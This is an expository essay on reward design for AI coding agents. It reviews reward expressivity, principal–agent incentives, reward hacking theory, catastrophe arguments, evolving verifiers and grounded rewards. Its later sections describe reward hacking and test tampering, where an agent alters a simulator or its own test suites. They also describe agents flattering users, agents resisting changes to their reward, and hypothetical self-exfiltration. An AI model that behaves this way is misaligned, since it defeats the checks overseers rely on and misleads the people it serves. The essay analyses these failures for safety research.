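This is less of a problem in practice because a well-chosen penalty per question can usually give the best agent within the limit a score as high as any other agent's, even though it ranks some of the others differently than the designer would. The method described earlier, which adjusts the penalty during training, searches for that value.

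### A task that no step-by-step reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the agent knows only its current position, no Markov reward makes exactly these policies the best.

A coding version shows why. An agent writes two files and may indent with tabs or spaces, but the files must match. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the two files. Whatever numbers the designer chooses,

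$$[r_1(\text{tabs}) + r_2(\text{tabs})] + [r_1(\text{spaces}) + r_2(\text{spaces})] = [r_1(\text{tabs}) + r_2(\text{spaces})] + [r_1(\text{spaces}) + r_2(\text{tabs})]$$

The left side adds the scores of the two matching pairs, and the right side adds the scores of the two mismatched pairs. The matching pairs therefore can't both score higher than both mismatched pairs.

The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a list of acceptable policies, for small environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a complete description of a small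 environment, which nobody has for a software project. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which is a concern for an agent that works on thousands of different projects.

Much of this difficulty disappears for the agents discussed here, because designers usually score the whole attempt. A script that reads both files can give 1 if the indentation matches and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring the whole attempt also works for many parts of user experience that depend on the session's history, such as not asking a question twice. A step-by-step reward can express them too if the agent's state records what it has already done.

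### Is scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further than Sutton and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company.

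Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent needs a *vector* of rewards, a list with one number for each objective. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't make some compromises score best, such as the Balanced agent in the earlier discussion of weights. Silver and colleagues could answer that a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A reward given only when the task succeeds and the user finds the session pleasant is still one number, and it can make Balanced the best.

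That answer works when the objectives are combined within one session. It fails when the goal concerns averages across many sessions. Suppose the designer wants to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worse off, novices or experts. One agent satisfies 90% of novices and 50% of experts, and another does the reverse. Using each agent half the time satisfies 70% of both groups, while using either alone leaves one group at 50%. No score for single sessions can rank the mixture above both agents, because the mixture's average score lies between theirs.

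Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a vector makes it easier to adapt, because an agent that has learned about each objective separately can change its behaviour quickly when the user's priorities change. An agent that has seen only the total cannot tell which part of its behaviour earned which part of the reward. An alternative is to state the priorities in the prompt and vary them during training, as Kalai and colleagues propose for penalties on wrong answers. Each attempt still gets one number, but the agent learns how its behaviour should depend on the priorities. Like a vector, this covers only objectives that the designer thought of in advance.

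Animals are a harder case to settle. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal has separate drives for hunger, thirst and company, and several signals for salt alone. Their opponents can reply that evolution produced these drives by selecting for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one number might similarly develop internal rewards, but think it is more practical for designers to build in the separate objectives.

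Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument is the most relevant to designers. A pebble collector clever enough to found a company might also do a great deal of damage to get pebbles, and a single score wouldn't show which concern it had sacrificed. With separate scores, a reviewer can see that Result C did well on correctness and badly on the size of the change. The separate scores still have to be weighed against each other. In their proposal, the agent learns a range of policies and then picks one with a utility function, which the people overseeing the agent can review and adjust.

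In reward design, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Methods such as GDPO use a vector of rewards, but they normalise each reward and then add them into one number, which determines whether training makes each attempt more or less likely. The designer can record every component while training on a single combination of them.

### Paying for what someone can measure

Even if one number could express the goal, someone has to calculate it. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which the designer of a household robot has to decide how much to penalize scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. *The Verification Horizon* adds that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that fails to meet one.

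The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A large bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so an employer who cares about all of them may do better with a small bonus or a fixed wage. Their best-known example is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and therefore spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

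Take an engineer who spends $t$ hours making tests pass and $u$ hours making the code clear. The employer can count passing tests but can't measure clarity. Suppose the engineer takes some pride in both and chooses the hours that maximise

$$(6 + b)\,t + 6u - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}tu$$

where $b$ is the bonus per hour's worth of test results. The squared terms make long hours tiring, and the last term makes each kind of work more tiring when there is more of the other. The solution is $t = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}b$ and $u = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}b$. Let the value to the employer, before paying the bonus, be $t \times u$, so that code is worthless if it either doesn't work or can't be understood.

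| Bonus $b$ | Hours on tests | Hours on clarity | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the engineer works longer and loses only a little clarity, but a large bonus is worse than none. An employer who looked only at the tests would see steady improvement down the table.

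In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, luck is another reason to keep incentives weak, because when it affects the measured result, the employer must pay a cautious worker extra to accept the risk. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to some people and the remaining tasks to others. A designer could similarly have one model write the code and another explain it to the user.

The analogy between an engineer and a trained agent fails in several ways. An agent has no wage, fatigue or dislike of risk. Its closest equivalent to the engineer's pride is the habits the model learned from human writing and code, which the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps to preserve. A limit on the length of an attempt can force a trade-off between tests and clarity, but unrewarded qualities don't always get worse. The questions that Sun and colleagues' agent asked were about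 as considerate after training on task success alone as they were before.

Weakening the incentive also works differently for an agent. If the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, cutting every reward to a tenth leaves every advantage unchanged. The designer would have to train for fewer steps or strengthen the penalty for drift instead. An engineer whose bonus ends can go back to writing clear code right away, but training changes the agent itself, so its habits may persist after the reward is removed.

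Designers also have an advantage over employers, since they can record everything the agent does. Clarity is hard to measure, but a sample of expert reviews can at least show whether it is getting worse. The model's conclusion that incentives should be weak is therefore most useful for qualities that even reviewers struggle to judge.

### When an imperfect reward is safe to optimise

Suppose the designer has written a good but imperfect proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could never lower the true reward. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

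$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Their main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. In this setting, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

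The theorem is so strict because policies can mix behaviours in any proportion. Suppose the goal values result A at 0, C at 0.9 and B at 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The proxy ranks all three correctly. But an agent that always produces C scores 0.9 on the goal and 0.5 on the proxy, while one that produces B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both, so the proxy ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

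| Agent | Average proxy reward | Average value under the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B 70% of the time, A 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Training on the proxy would favour the second agent, even though it is worse. The proxy is safe under every mixture only if it gets both the order of the results and the gaps between them right.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is, or only policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where some imperfect proxy is always unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable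 because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

If the robot can randomize its choices, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 from this proxy, but its true value is 1.9. A robot that cleans only the attic earns more from the proxy, 1, but its true value is also only 1.

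For a coding agent, the finite environment is a tolerable assumption, since attempts have a maximum length and the state can include everything the agent has done. But a network can't represent every possible policy, because there are far more possible histories than parameters, so the theorem may not cover the policies that training can reach. This is only modest reassurance, because the example with A, B and C needs only an agent that can vary how often it produces each result, and language models can do that.

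The larger gap is between a proxy being hackable and an agent actually hacking it. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even policies that training would never produce. It also counts cases where the proxy undervalues a very good outcome. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a proxy that gave no credit for doing so would do little harm. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest that future work should measure how many pairs a proxy ranks wrongly, and by how much, among the policies that training is likely to pass through.

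A designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that does best on the proxy. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, but it does cover whether optimising the proxy has left the agent worse than the reference, which matters a great deal to the designer.

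### Leaving something out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) considers a proxy that omits part of the goal. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of the result, optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low under suitable assumptions. The main assumptions are that each improvement is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of everything else.

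Suppose an agent has ten units of effort, spends $t$ on tests and $u$ on clarity, and the true value is $\ln t + \ln u$. An even split gives 3.2. If the proxy counts only tests, the agent keeps moving effort from clarity to tests. With nine units on tests the value is 2.2, with 9.99 it is −2.3, and it falls without limit as $u$ approaches zero. When little effort is left on clarity, moving more of it to tests loses far more value than it gains.

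Two features of ordinary training soften this result. A reward of 1 for passing all the tests stops rising once they pass, so it gives the agent no reason to keep taking effort from clarity. The loss is also usually limited, because a user can discard an unreadable change. But a reward for speed or brevity can keep rising for longer, and discarding a change doesn't restore a customer database that the agent has deleted.

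### The argument that capable agents make any fixed reward dangerous

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the safety tests.

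Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward rearranges the world into something that humans would almost certainly hate. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two. The central theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

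$$\text{bits needed} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $\varepsilon$ reflects how well the agent would do by maximising a random reward, and $D$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two attempts supplies at most one bit, so learning such a reward from comparisons alone would take billions of comparisons.

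Dividing by $p$ accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the reward has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can usually reach at least one.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of any other, so an agent that learns users hate losing one database learns nothing about losing another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. "The dates are right and the change is small" describes a vast number of outcomes, and in almost any project a capable agent could reach at least one of them. For such a group, $p$ is close to 1, and the example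 needs about 4 bits.

The paper's estimate for a coding agent is also doubtful. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and multiplies that by millions or billions of outcomes. A record of everything that happens may well be that large, but by the paper's own analysis, the requirement depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. Safe outcomes could be extremely rare among all conceivable ones, but the paper doesn't estimate how rare.

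The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of the proxy. Current training stops well short of that, and companies usually release a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising the reward, and leave its safety as an open question. More hopefully, they also prove that under mild conditions, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and level of optimisation do better than an uninformed agent. This fits the familiar curve in which performance on the goal rises before it falls, but the proof doesn't show where the peak is.

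The mechanism in the energy example is realistic even if the theorem's numbers aren't. An agent has to be quite competent to rewrite a simulator without breaking the tests, and coding agents have already made similar changes to their own test suites. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any failure once someone identifies it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

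### Changing the verifier as the agent improves

All these results assume that the reward stays fixed. The Qwen Team claims that no fixed reward stays effective and wants verifiers to develop alongside agents. It describes a repeating cycle in which a verifier guides the agent until the agent either exploits it or gets full marks so often that the scores stop being informative. The designers then improve the verifier, and progress resumes until the next limit.

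The practical advice is good, but the claim is too strong. The Qwen Team cites Skalse and colleagues in calling reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, although they note that a hackable reward may never be hacked. The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide every interesting question about what a program does for all possible programs. A verifier doesn't have to do that, because it can reject any program it can't confirm to be correct, though this means rejecting some good ones.

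Formal mathematics is the clearest counterexample. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof system. As the agent improved, it needed harder problems, but the rules for accepting a proof didn't have to become stricter. This works because a formal statement specifies the task completely, unlike a request such as "dates are broken in the export", which leaves out a great deal.

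For ordinary coding, the evidence favours updating the verifier, but it is mostly indirect. The Qwen Team's regularly updated monitor did well, but the team compared it only with using no monitor. A direct test would compare an agent trained with a regularly updated monitor to one trained with the same monitor left unchanged.

Changing the verifier also creates problems. If the score rises from 70% in June to 75% in July, the agent may have improved or the new judge may be more lenient. The designer can check by having both judges score the same saved attempts. If each new judge comes from the same family of models as the agent, both may miss the same errors, so a fixed set of attempts that experts have scored by hand remains useful. Updating the verifier after a failure does not help if that first failure is irreversible, as a deliberately concealed attack or a citywide blackout might be.

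### Letting users choose among measured signals

Silver and Sutton propose a way for the reward to change with the user. They argue that rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action limit an agent to strategies the expert appreciates. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would depend on whether people who ate the cake found it tasty, rather than on an expert's guess about the recipe. Other grounded signals include exam results, costs, error rates and hours of sleep.

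No single signal of this kind would make an agent generally useful, so they suggest that the user's goal should determine which signals count. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the combination over time. A simple version of the idea has two levels:

$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i s_i\Big]$$

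The $s_i$ are the measured signals and the $w_i$ are their weights. The lower level trains a policy $\pi_w$ on the weighted signals, and the upper level searches for the weights that maximize user satisfaction, $U$. Silver and Sutton also allow a neural network to calculate the reward from what passes between the agent, its user and its surroundings, which could be much more flexible than a weighted sum.

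For the date export, the signals might be failed imports reported by customers, files changed, questions asked and edits that the developer later reversed. If developers complain about 40-file rewrites, the upper level gives more weight to the number of files changed. A little feedback could then guide a lot of training. This division of labour suits the three demands quite well because the signals are verifiable and the feedback connects them to the goal and to user experience. But the upper level can weight only signals that someone has measured. If none of them reflects clarity, no weighting will reward it, and the agent will have the same problem as the engineer with the bonus.

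In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes argues that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. One of his objections is that the agent can exploit the feedback. In his deliberately extreme example, an agent rewarded for human approval kidnaps people's families to force them to approve. Chatbots have already exploited feedback in milder ways, by learning to flatter users or to say goodbye too often.

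Byrnes's other objection is that an agent may not pursue the reward as written. The agents he has in mind make plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and the estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Normally the reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but if the plan is to copy itself out of the laboratory or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they don't want it to change what they care about. An agent might resist changes to its reward for the same reason, which would block the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme.

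Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that user feedback lets the reward function identify and correct misalignment as it appears. That is believable for faults that users notice and can undo, such as a sprawling rewrite, but much less convincing for hidden faults. As Byrnes puts it, a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. He is writing mainly about future systems that get nearly all their ability from reinforcement learning. His argument applies less directly to today's coding agents, which also learn a lot from human text, but it becomes more relevant as companies do more reinforcement learning.

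The more freedom the upper level has, the more it can go wrong. If it can only adjust the weights on four signals from the date export, and none of them measures praise, it has no direct way to reward flattery. But a neural network that reads the whole conversation could learn that compliments tend to come before good ratings, and reward the agent for giving them. A cautious designer would therefore start with a short list of signals, change the weights slowly, and give the most weight to what developers report after opening the exported file.
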